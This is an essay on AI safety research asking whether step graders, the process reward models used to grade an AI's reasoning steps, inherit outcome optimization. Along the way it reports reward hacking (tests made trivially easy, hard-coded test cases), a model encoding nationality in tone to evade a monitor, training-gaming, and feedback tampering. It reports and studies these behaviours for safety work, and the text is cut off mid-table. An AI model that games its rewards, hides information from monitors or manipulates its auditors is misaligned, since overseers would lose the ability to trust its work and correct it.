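# Whether AI graders of reasoning steps inherit the outcome optimization they replace

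## What is a step grader, and why does its own training matter?

Process supervision trains an AI model by basing its reward on each step of its reasoning, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the final result. Researchers have developed process supervision mostly on language models that solve math problems in writing. Marking every step by hand is slow and expensive, so a second AI model, the step grader, usually does it. The grader must itself be trained, often on final results. Process supervision should relieve the pressure to reach the right result by any means, but a grader trained on final results may bring that pressure back.

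*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about Tyrion, who changes his face mask two times every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The problem is to find how many masks he uses every two days. A language model correctly wrote that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", that "there are 2 days in a day", and that 6 × 2 = 12. The final answer is right even though the second step is nonsense. DeepMind researchers had trained this model on final answers only, and they chose the example because it was a bad one.

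The *policy* is the model that writes the solution, producing each step from the problem and the steps so far. An *outcome grader* is an AI model that scores a whole solution by whether its final result is right, so a good one gives Tyrion's solution a high score. A *step grader* scores the individual steps, and a good one passes the first line and fails the second. Papers call the two an outcome reward model (ORM) and a process reward model (PRM). The outcome grader of Uesato and colleagues also produces a number after every step, so the output format does not distinguish the two. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes them by whether they evaluate if the answer ends up correct or if the reasoning steps are sound.

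Lambert sets a third object beside these, the *value function*: the reward still to expect from a given point in a solution if a given policy carries on from there. When the only reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value after steps $s_1, \dots, s_t$ is simply

$$V(s_1,\dots,s_t) = \Pr(\text{right final answer} \mid s_1,\dots,s_t).$$

After Tyrion's second line, this number is close to 1, so a grader that has learned the value function will give that line a high score, even though a grader of correctness should reject it.

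Model-written solutions that reach the right final answer are more likely to contain a wrong step when the problem is hard. Experts who read such solutions for *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, a collection at competition and Olympiad level.

### The safety case for grading steps

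Stuhlmüller and Byun made the general argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written for Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit. Nobody knows how to write down an objective like "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so trainers use proxies that do not fully separate what seems good from what is good. A weak system cannot do much with the difference, but a capable one will exploit it whenever compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is an easier way to get a high evaluation than doing the work. The alternative is to trust a result because of how it came about, as engineers did when they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a plan they understood.

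Stuhlmüller and Byun place many systems somewhere in the middle of a spectrum and expect a steady pull towards the outcome end. Tuning all the parts of a system to one overall metric almost always improves that metric, but after enough tuning, the parts' outputs no longer mean what the designers intended. The score from a step grader, for example, should mean that a step is right, but it may come to mean something else if engineers adjust the grader until the policy gets more final answers right.

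OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) similarly argues that rewarding steps trains a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse, while rewarding outcomes may reward an unaligned process. In OpenAI's tests on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the step grader also picked solutions with right answers more often than the outcome grader did, so the safer method did not reduce performance there. The claim about human endorsement depends on the step grader's marks being based, directly or indirectly, on human judgments.

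There is direct but noisy evidence that outcome rewards produce worse reasoning. Uesato and colleagues compared a policy trained on final answers with one trained to imitate human solutions. The two got the answer wrong about equally often (23.5% and 22.3% of problems), but among solutions with right answers, 19.8% of the first policy's had a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. These step-error rates are averages over raters. Counting only errors that both raters saw lowers them to 7.9% and 4.8%, while counting every error that either saw raises them to 31.7% and 18.0%.

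Their other argument concerns *tampering*, which means corrupting the source of one's own feedback. If training rewards an assistant for a user's total satisfaction over repeated interactions, the assistant gains by nudging the user towards tastes that are easy to satisfy. This incentive disappears if the user evaluates each action separately and each action is rewarded only for its own evaluation. A nudge today may still change what the user wants next month, but the higher ratings that follow are credited to next month's actions, so training does not select for the nudge. The assistant could still nudge the user by accident. Uesato and colleagues prefer this approach to watching for tampering and penalizing it, because only tampering that somebody can detect can be penalized. They did not test the argument, and could not have done so with grade-school word problems.

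*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes a stricter version. The agent asks for feedback on an action sampled separately from the one it carries out, so carrying out an action that corrupts the feedback does not improve that action's own score.

The tampering argument holds under two conditions, and a step grader can break either of them. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah state both in a post on MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). The first is that no action may receive credit for the rewards of later actions. Grading every step does not guarantee this, because a trainer can score each step and still credit early steps with the scores of later ones. *MONA* (2025), the paper behind the post, gives each action an immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, and optimizes each action for that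 sum alone.

The other condition is that the overseer's estimate must rest on how good the action looks beforehand, not on what actually followed. Farquhar and colleagues allow the estimate to come from a forecasting exercise, a language model's opinion, or thousands of hours of human research, but they rule out "synthetic process rewards which are reverse-engineered from outcomes". This excludes much of the work on step graders, because a standard way to get step labels cheaply is to compute them from final answers.

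### Byrnes's doubts

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes writes that it is "almost a shell game" to call supervision of an AI's printed steps process-based. A transcript looks like a process because it shows one step after another, but nobody sees the thinking the model does between steps, so each printed step is itself the outcome of a black box.

Byrnes then considers a version that Holden Karnofsky explained to him. The model thinks in isolation, auditors judge some of its proposed steps before anyone carries them out, and each training update applies only to the thinking since the previous step. Byrnes grants that this solves one narrow problem, because training no longer reinforces small, unnoticed grabs for power that happen to help with a task. The model still learns to propose steps that look better than they are, and he expects it to drift into manipulating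 the auditors through its explanations, though he thinks this is much less dangerous than an escape. Training may also leave the model with goals that differ from the reward, and he thinks process supervision does little about that. His strongest complaint is that a powerful AI under this regime could, he suspects, do nothing significant.

OpenAI's result on MATH points the other way on cost, but it comes from short problems with known answers, while Byrnes is discussing future systems that learn by reinforcement roughly as a brain does. He says his view may not apply to language models. The black-box objection does apply to them, and it applies twice when an AI model does the grading, because the step and its grade are both outputs of trained networks. Unlike a human auditor, who brings knowledge from outside the training run, a step grader relies on whatever its own training taught it.

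### Reward hacking and training-gaming

Two kinds of misbehaviour need separate names. The first, *reward hacking*, is getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, whether or not the model understands that it is in training. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which earned reward for passing those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests so easy that trivial code passed them. The training method MONA removed that two-step scheme, but in some runs the model still wrote a function with one long if-else statement that handled each test case individually. A model can learn either trick through trial and error alone.

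*Training-gaming* is understanding the training process and choosing outputs because they will score well in it. It need not involve reward hacking, which produces bad work with a high score and can be detected by looking closely enough at the work. A policy that knows a strict grader will read every line may write a flawless derivation for that reason. Because the derivation is as good as an honest one, inspecting it may not reveal the training-gaming, and problems would appear only later, when the policy believes that nobody is grading.

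### What a grader can learn from

A step grader can learn from final results, from people's marks on individual steps, or from another AI model's judgments. It can also be trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on any of these. For example, a *generative judge* writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and may receive a reward when the verdict matches a label.

Final results enter a step grader's training in two main ways. One is through rollout labels, which are made by having a model complete the solution several times from a given step and a program count the right answers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the rollout labels in Math-Shepherd, an early system, remove the need for human annotation of steps but remain "anchored to the final target". The other way, used by a system called PRIME, is to derive step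 rewards directly from outcome labels, which grade whole solutions. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes this dependence on final results as a limitation and proposes a grader that learns from neither step labels nor outcome labels.

Step labels can also come from people. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates human labels high on fidelity and low on scale. Its main example is PRM800K, a dataset for which people checked the steps of model-written solutions. Some step graders combine human labels with outcome training. Uesato and colleagues had only 1,560 solutions with human step labels, so they started their step grader from the parameters of their outcome grader and then trained it further on the human labels. The name "process reward model" doesn't indicate which of these sources a grader learned from. As Lambert points out, a grader that learned from rollouts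 still goes by that name if its training used a label for each step.

### Three senses of "inherit"

The claim that a step grader inherits outcome optimization can mean three different things:

- The labels carry outcome information. The marks from which the grader learned depended in some way on actual final results or on reference answers.
- The policy's incentive is the outcome incentive. A policy that maximizes the grader's score behaves like one that maximizes its chance of a right final result.
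- The grader pursues its own score. It gives a verdict because that verdict will score well in the grader's training. In its full form this is training-gaming, with the grader as the model in training.

Each can hold without the others, and Tyrion's masks are enough to show it.

Outcome information can enter a step grader's training labels and have little further effect. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the reference solution next to the model's solution and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake, so the annotators knew the right answer before they began. But a grader that has learned their labels well will reject the claim that there are 2 days in a day, even though the solution reaches the correct answer, 12, so the policy cannot get full marks for the final answer alone. Fitting a network to a fixed set of labels also does not, on the face of it, give the network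 a preference about how it scores.

To isolate the outcome incentive, suppose a teacher reads unfinished solutions without an answer key and never learns how any of them end. She marks each step by how likely the writer now is to finish with the right number. If her forecasts are accurate, a grader trained on them still learns the value function, and a policy that always picks the highest-scoring step picks the one most likely to lead to a right answer. Tyrion's second line passes because it contains 6 × 2 = 12. Farquhar and colleagues would permit marks of this kind, since the teacher cannot reward a trick she fails to foresee. This protects against tampering, but not against bad reasoning that visibly leads to the right answer.

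Illustrating how a grader might pursue its own score takes a more speculative example. Suppose annotators without an answer key mark whether each step is correct, and a generative judge earns reward for matching them. The judge has learned that the annotators tend to overlook mistakes about units, and that its training compares its verdicts with theirs. It detects the slip about days but passes the line anyway. The judge is gaming its training, even though the labels contain no final results. The policy then has an incentive to please inattentive readers rather than to reach the right final answer. Whether real training produces such a judge depends on conditions that this invented example assumes.

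The remedies also differ. Hiding the answer key would fix the labels of Uesato and colleagues but not the teacher's, since she never had a key. Asking her whether a step is correct, instead of whether it will lead to a correct answer, would fix hers. The judge already has labels for whether each step is correct.

### What ProcessBench measures

Much of the evidence on step graders uses ProcessBench, a test built by Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems from four public collections, from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to Olympiad mathematics. For each solution, the grader must identify the earliest wrong step or say that every step is correct. Steps after the first error are not scored, because it is hard to say whether valid algebra is right or wrong when it uses an incorrect value, such as x = 2 where x is 3.

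Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics checked the solutions for mistakes. Three experts, out of at most five, had to agree on each solution, and the team discarded about 30% of solutions because too few agreed. The experts could see the reference answers, because many hesitated without them. The team also dropped the under 1% of solutions in which the experts found no mistake but the final answer was wrong. The benchmark therefore contains some outcome information.

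The score is an F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies: one on flawed solutions, where the grader must find the exact step, and one on fully correct solutions, where it must raise no alarm. Zheng and colleagues trained a grader of their own on the human labels of PRM800K. On the GSM8K part it got 53.1% of the flawed solutions and 95.3% of the correct ones, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 53.1 \times 95.3}{53.1 + 95.3} = 68.2.$$

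The ordinary average would be 74.2. The harmonic mean (F1) stays near the lower of the two numbers, so graders that approve nearly everything score low. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a general mathematics model that the team prompted to act as a critic, passed every correct GSM8K solution but located the error in only 15.5% of the flawed ones. Its average is 57.8 and its F1 is 26.8.

An F1 can still hide the failure that Tyrion's solution illustrates, because the flawed group includes solutions with both wrong and right answers. In the GSM8K part, only 7 of the 207 flawed solutions reach the right answer, so a grader could miss all seven and still get an F1 of 98. In the Omni-MATH part, 259 of the 759 flawed solutions do, so a grader that trusts right answers would have a much lower F1.

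## What does a grader trained on final answers reward?

A program can check a final answer against a known one, but it cannot check a step. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) still gets step labels from such a program. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer and measures that potential with rollout labels.

### Rollout labels

Take a problem with a known answer and a written solution to it. To label step $t$, cut the solution off after that step and have a language model, the *completer*, finish it $K$ times. Write $c_k = 1$ if the $k$-th continuation ends in the right answer and $c_k = 0$ if it does not. The two usual rollout labels are

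$$\text{soft label} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k, \qquad \text{hard label} = \max_k c_k .$$

The soft label is the share of right answers. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds.

To label each step, Wang and colleagues used eight continuations from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They labeled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems this way. They trained their grader on the hard labels because a language model can learn to output one of two tokens, for "has potential" and "no potential", without changing its architecture. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) describes a grader that learns to predict the percentage instead.

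Each continuation after step $t$ succeeds with probability $V_t$, the value at that point under the completer's policy. The soft label averages the outcomes of $K$ continuations, so it is an unbiased but noisy estimate of $V_t$. With eight continuations and a true value of 0.5, its standard error is about 0.18. The hard label instead has an expected value of $1-(1-V_t)^K$, the probability that at least one of $K$ continuations succeeds. For eight continuations, this is 0.90 when $V_t = 0.25$ and 0.34 when $V_t = 0.05$.

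Neither label depends on whether the step is true. The value after Tyrion's second line is close to 1, so the line passes under both kinds of label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition adds some noise, but report that the grader is still useful. Reinforcement learning with its step scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, compared with 81.8% using an outcome grader. On MATH, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with the step scores and to 31.3% with the outcome grader. These results count correct final answers, so they don't measure how often such a grader passes a bad step.

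Instead of sampling, *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model to predict, after every step, whether the whole solution will be correct. It proves that the best possible predictor of this kind estimates the same quantity as sampling, the chance of reaching the correct answer. It then labels steps by the relative change in that prediction, and a large enough drop marks the first error.

### Why the rewards add up to the final reward

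Let $V_0$ be the success rate before the first step. After the last step the answer is on the page, so $V_T$ is simply the final reward $R$, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Now reward each step with the change in value it brought about, $r_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$, and add up the rewards for a whole solution:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = (V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \dots + (V_T - V_{T-1}) = R - V_0 .$$

In the sum of step rewards, every value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. $V_0$ depends on the problem and the completer, and nothing the policy writes can change it. A policy that maximizes its expected total step reward therefore maximizes its chance of a correct final answer, just as it would with a single reward at the end.

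Suppose the success rate starts at 0.5, then changes to 0.75, 0.25 and 1 after the three steps of a solution. Suppose also that the labels come from four continuations per step, which happen to succeed at these same rates.

| | Success rate afterwards | Change in value | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | | |
| Step 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Step 3 | 1 | +0.75 | 1 |

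The changes sum to 0.5, the final value of 1 minus the starting value of 0.5. Step 2 is a blunder that removes two thirds of the chance of success, but one continuation in four still recovers, so its hard label is 1, the same as for the good steps around it. The change in value at step 2 is negative, but step 3 reverses the whole loss. A careful solution whose success rate goes 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 1 gains 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, which also sum to 0.5. Training on the total therefore favors the careful solution only because blunders often end in wrong answers, and training on final answers alone would favor it for the same reason.

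This is a special case of a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 about *potential-based shaping*, a way of adding rewards to speed up learning. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) restates it. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, called a potential, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Over a run of $T$ moves, this changes the total return by $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The starting term is the same for every policy. The end term vanishes in an endless discounted run if the potential is bounded, and in a solution of finite length if the potential of every finished solution is set to zero. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi = V$ for unfinished solutions, the last step then receives $R - V_{T-1}$ and the sum is the one above. Because every policy's return shifts by the same amount,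 as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies, not just which one is best.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clarifies that, under the theorem, no policy can raise its total reward by looping, although single moves in a loop can earn positive rewards. This corrects the common overstatement that a loop earns no shaping reward. A policy that restates the problem ten times before solving it therefore gains nothing from the repetition. By the theorem's converse, among rewards added to individual moves, only the potential-based kind (apart from adding a constant or rescaling by a positive factor) is sure to preserve the best policies without further assumptions about the environment.

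### Where the equivalence breaks

Many systems do not reward the change in value, so the derivation does not cover them. The simplest alternative is to reward each step with the value itself. The solution in the table would then receive 0.75 + 0.25 + 1 = 2, and a policy that restated its first step ten times at a success rate of 0.75 would gain another 7.5. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) constructs an environment in which the best policy under this reward falls at least 1/3 short of the best achievable result, where total reward lies between 0 and 1. The failure also occurred in practice in *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), where policies trained on the raw values of a strong completer learned to rephrase the question and never solved it, because a strong completer succeeds from a rephrased question as easily as from a real first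 step. *Math-Shepherd*'s own reinforcement learning gives a reward at the end of each step, and its method section does not mention subtracting the previous score.

Another departure is to combine the step scores by a rule other than addition. Wang and colleagues rank finished solutions by their lowest step score. With the success rates above, the solution with the blunder scores 0.25 and the careful one 0.75, so the minimum separates two solutions that the sum does not. A product also separates them (0.19 against 0.68), but it penalizes length, since ten steps at 0.9 multiply to 0.35. Both rules discourage a policy from writing steps that hinder the completer from reaching the correct answer, and to that extent they reward something closer to care. They don't discourage steps like Tyrion's second line, which doesn't hinder the completer.

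The theorem allows any potential, so even large errors in grading unfinished solutions cancel out and leave the incentive unchanged, provided that the final reward is the true one. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Devlin and Kudenko extended the result in 2012 to potentials that change over time, so retraining the grader does not have to break it. But if nobody checks the final answer and the grader also scores the finished solution, the total reward becomes the grader's last estimate minus its first, and the policy learns to produce solutions that the grader overrates. The step grader is then in effect an outcome grader, with the same weaknesses. Errors in grading unfinished solutions can also misdirect the policy's search in a limited training run, even if they would not change where an unlimited one ends up.

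When a model other than the policy completes the solutions, its success rate is still a potential, so the sum still equals the final reward minus a constant. Jia and colleagues prove a version of this for any completer, allowing for errors in the estimates. The subtler problem is that a grade read as a judgment of one step now depends on which model finished the solution. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes errors in both directions. A capable completer can correct a wrong step, which then gets a good label, while a weak one can make a later mistake that lowers the label of a correct step.

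Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven completers with human labels on part of PRM800K. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 67%, and larger completers did not do better. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, had the best F1, 0.70, while a general model with 32 billion got 0.55. They then used an AI judge to find continuations that reached the right answer by explicitly correcting the step being labeled, and counted those as failures. This raised F1 from 0.52 to 0.69 for one 7-billion-parameter completer. So a fair part of the noise in these labels comes from completers recovering from mistakes.

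### A step grader without step labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, leave out the completions altogether. They start from two language models, a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that stays fixed and a model $\pi_\theta$ that they train, and define the score of a whole solution $y$ as

$$r_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

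where $\beta$ is a scaling constant. Training on outcome labels pushes this score up for solutions with right answers and down for the others. That makes an outcome grader, if an unusual one. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

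These terms are the step rewards, and they make up the *implicit* step grader. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, a step that is four times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model gets a reward of $0.05 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.07$. The step rewards add up to $r_\theta(y)$ by construction, so they are an outcome grade split across the steps, and this grader's inheritance of outcome optimization needs no separate proof.

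Yuan and colleagues show that the running total $q_t$ of these rewards is

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, y_{\le t}\right],$$

with the average taken over the reference model's continuations from step $t$. They call this an exact expectation of the outcome reward, which is a little generous. It is an exponential average, which gives the best continuations extra weight. As $\beta$ grows it approaches the ordinary mean, which corresponds to the soft label, and as $\beta$ shrinks it approaches the maximum, which corresponds to the hard one. Yuan and colleagues see an advantage in sitting between the two, since the hard label overestimates the value and the soft label underestimates it when the completer is weak. The identity itself is pure algebra and holds for any two language models, including two that nobody has trained on anything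 relevant. Any connection between $q_t$ and right answers has to come from the outcome labels.

The saving is large. Eight continuations from each step of a ten-step solution make 80 generations, and Yuan and colleagues put the cost of rollout labeling at 38.8 times the computation needed to train an outcome grader. On MATH their grader picked right answers more often than their own reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd*, and further training on *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels brought no improvement. That is what one would expect if rollout labels and outcome labels carry much the same information. The test counted right final answers among the selected solutions, though, so it might have missed an improvement in judging steps. (PRIME, mentioned earlier, keeps updating a grader of this kind while the policy trains.)

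Training on final answers can also reward individual steps, even without a step grader. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, samples a group of solutions to one problem and makes those with above-average final rewards more likely. Suppose three of the solutions open with the same step, and two of the three end in the right answer. The algorithm then pushes the probability of the shared step up twice and down once. The net effect is the same as if the step had earned a reward of 2/3 each time, which is the soft label it would get from three continuations. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO's objective equals the one with these step rewards when the algorithm makes one update per batch and weights all tokens alike. If no solutions share an opening, the step rewards reduce to the final reward, but Sullivan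 and Koller found that shared openings were very common when they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Rewarding progress

Even if the changes in value add up to nothing new, Setlur and colleagues argue that computing them helps a policy find right answers sooner. They intend step rewards to inherit outcome optimization, as an indirect way to maximize final accuracy. They argue against grading steps for mathematical correctness, because a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to the answer.

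In their first example, a search program extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the most promising. One candidate step lowers the success rate of a strong partial solution by 0.05, and another raises that of a weaker one by 0.20. A search that ranks by value, meaning the success rate after the step, keeps the harmful step because the solution it extends was already strong. Ranking partly by the change in value gives the weaker solution a chance of being kept.

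In reinforcement learning there is a catch. A policy's own changes in value add nothing, since standard algorithms already compute them from final rewards. Setlur and colleagues therefore estimate the changes under a different completer, which they call the *prover*, and weight the update for step $a$ in state $s$ by

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s,a).$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the policy's chance of success after the step, $A^\mu$ is the change in the prover's chance of success, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. The bonus counts only towards the step that earned it. If it also counted towards earlier steps, the bonuses would telescope and leave a scaled-up outcome reward.

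The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak, because if it succeeds from every step or from none, its chance of success barely changes between steps. In search, a good prover was the policy itself, given four attempts at each problem with the best one kept. In reinforcement learning with Gemma models, the 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for the 9-billion-parameter policy. Training with these bonuses gave over 7% higher test accuracy than training on outcome rewards alone, and the smaller policy matched the accuracy of outcome-only training with about a sixth of the samples. Earlier automated step graders had improved on outcome graders by only 1–2%. The method aims only to produce more right answers, and these results show that it does.

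### What outcome data can teach

Jia and colleagues approach the relation between steps and outcomes statistically, by asking how much more data a learner needs if it sees only the total reward of each run and not the reward for each step. Their learner fits a reward function for single steps so that its sums match the observed totals, by least squares. For any policy $\pi$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted function $\hat r$ then satisfies

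$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|\mathcal D|}}.$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected total reward, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the same total under the fitted reward function. $H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal D|$ the number of runs in the data and $|\mathcal R|$ the number of reward functions under consideration. The coverage term $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes that action in that state to how often the policy that collected the data did. Apart from powers of $H$, the bound resembles the one step-level data would give, and Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision up to such factors.

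For language models, the theorem's strength depends mostly on the coverage assumption. The theorem is strong when many different runs pass through the same states, as when a robot crosses a room by different routes. In written reasoning the state is the whole text so far, so two solutions that differ in one early word never reach the same state afterward. The ratio for the last step is then the ratio of the new and old policies' probabilities for the entire solution. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps, the ratio is $2^{20}$, over a million, and the data requirement grows in proportion. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage condition reduces to the trajectory-level one when language models are trained token by token.

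The theorem also assumes that the data are independent runs from one fixed policy, that the true step-reward function is among the candidates, and that each observed total is the sum of the true step rewards. If the true reward is for correct reasoning, a solution like Tyrion's violates the last assumption, because its outcome gets full marks even though one of its steps deserves none. The theorem bounds the error in a policy's total reward, not the error on each step. Errors on single steps can cancel within a solution, so a fitted function may predict totals well and still be wrong about which step was bad. The result therefore supports using outcome data to get correct outcomes, but it doesn't show that outcome data can teach a grader to find mistakes that leave the outcome intact.

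### Crediting each step only with its own grade

The telescoping argument assumes that a step receives credit for the rewards of later steps. The training method in *MONA* removes that credit, so rewards are not summed across steps. Outcome pressure still passes through the grader when grades are based on the value function, because each grade already includes a prediction of the final outcome.

An agent might be repairing a program while a grader, trained to predict whether the tests will pass, scores each step by how much it raises the predicted chance of passing. If that chance is now 0.3, an honest repair that raises it to 0.6 earns +0.3. Rewriting the tests so that any program passes raises it to 1 and earns +0.7, the highest possible grade. The agent can earn this grade without foresight or credit for anything that happens later. If the grader is then updated to reflect the agent's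 new behaviour and the cycle repeats, the procedure is essentially policy iteration, a textbook method for maximizing long-run reward one step at a time.

In the MONA paper's test-writing experiment, a language model graded the first step by scoring whether each test was valid and correct for the stated problem. The experiment came out well because this score did not depend on whether later code would pass. The score was far from perfect, since it ignored how much of the problem the tests covered, but the short-sighted agent's programs still did better on a separate set of good tests than those of an agent with ordinary training. If the first grade had instead been a prediction of whether the code would pass the tests, the best first step would have been to write an easy test.

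Farquhar and colleagues ran a similar comparison in another setting. A language model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant based on the rewrite. The data are constructed so that the correct decision always agrees with nationality but agrees with the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide nationality from a monitor by encoding it in tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. Short-sighted training prevented this when a language model graded the rewritten text. The encoding returned when the researchers instead had a frozen copy of the decision-maker finish the task and scored its decision, and changing only the stated nationality again changed the outcome. Short-sighted training had removed the agent's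 incentive to coordinate with its own future self, but this grade still rewarded it for coordinating with the frozen model. The grade is effectively a rollout label, and the paper lists *Math-Shepherd*'s method among those that its conditions rule out.

The paper ranks sources of approval roughly by safety. The safest is an overseer who predicts whether a step would help them finish the task themselves, followed by an overseer who predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues. Third is a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market. Next are simulations in which the overseer finishes the task, then simulations in which the AI does. The least safe source is the real results, and using them amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. Rollout labels belong with the simulations that an AI finishes. The paper notes that a perfect simulator would give incentives similar to ordinary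 training, and for written mathematics the simulator is perfect, since continuing the text is the task.

A trained grader that stays frozen is somewhat safer than this suggests, because it gets no feedback on what its grades lead to. It can reward only tricks it learned from its training data, so a policy that invents a new one may get no credit for it. The grader resembles the prediction market in that respect, and it shares the market's weakness. Traders who spot the hidden nationality will forecast a high reward and bid accordingly, and no one will mention that the reward is for something nobody wanted. An honest human forecaster, like the teacher without an answer key, would also give the rewritten tests full marks. Approval has to come from someone or something that judges whether the step is a good way to do the task, and that would mark down rewritten tests on seeing them.

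A policy trained on such approval will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which looked like a blunder to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. They do not recommend the method for today's systems because they think developers can still detect and patch reward hacking in them.

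## Do outcome-trained graders miss bad reasoning that reaches the right answer?

Rollout labels estimate a value function, which penalizes a wrong step only if it makes a correct final answer less likely. But a grader is a neural network fitted to a finite set of these labels, and it may learn something other than the value function. The earliest experiment on this question suggests that it can learn something better.

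### A hopeful result on easy problems

Uesato and colleagues trained their outcome grader on 96 model-written solutions to each problem. They gave every step in a solution the same outcome label, based only on whether the final answer was right. On a held-out set of 162 solutions, the grader's predictions matched human step labels for 85% of steps but matched outcome labels for only 77%.

Part of this gap can arise even if the grader doesn't check the steps. Suppose a five-step solution goes wrong at step 4. The outcome label is "incorrect" for all five steps, while the human labels are "correct" for the first three. At step 2 the mistake hasn't happened yet, so the best forecast of the final answer is "probably right", which matches the human label. But Uesato and colleagues found similar results for the last step alone, where there are no later steps to forecast. They suspect that recognizing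 correct steps is simpler for the network than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the solution's answer.

Their best evidence comes from using the grader to choose among solutions. A policy trained to imitate human solutions wrote 96 attempts at each test problem. When a solution was picked at random from those that reached the majority answer, 11.4% of the right-answer solutions contained a wrong step. The rate was 4.4% when the outcome grader chose the solution and 3.5% when the step grader did. These rates cover only solutions with right answers, so a grader sensitive only to the answer should have left the rate roughly unchanged. The improvement also holds when counting only errors that both raters saw (4.8% against 0.6%).

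In an experiment by Uesato and colleagues, training a policy on an outcome grader's favorite solutions reduced reasoning errors, but the whole improvement was in errors that only one of two raters marked. They started from a model that had seen five worked examples, then repeatedly generated solutions, selected some and trained the policy to imitate them. When they selected every solution with a right answer, 12.4% of the resulting policy's right-answer solutions contained wrong steps. When they selected the grader's favorites instead, 5.5% did. The outcome grader also chose the test solutions in both cases. Counting only errors that both raters marked, the rate was 2.1% with the first method and 2.6% with the second.

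Uesato and colleagues warned against generalizing their result, because in problems like theirs a wrong step is unlikely to lead to the right answer. They expected outcome labels to be a poorer substitute for step labels in domains where bad behaviour may improve the outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction. Outcome labels later turned out to be a poorer substitute in harder mathematics too.

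### Three sources of labels

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained step graders with 7 billion parameters on labels from different sources and tested them on ProcessBench. The table gives the graders' F1 scores and Zheng and colleagues' figures for the share of right-answer solutions in each part of the benchmark that contain a wrong step.

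| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860k | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
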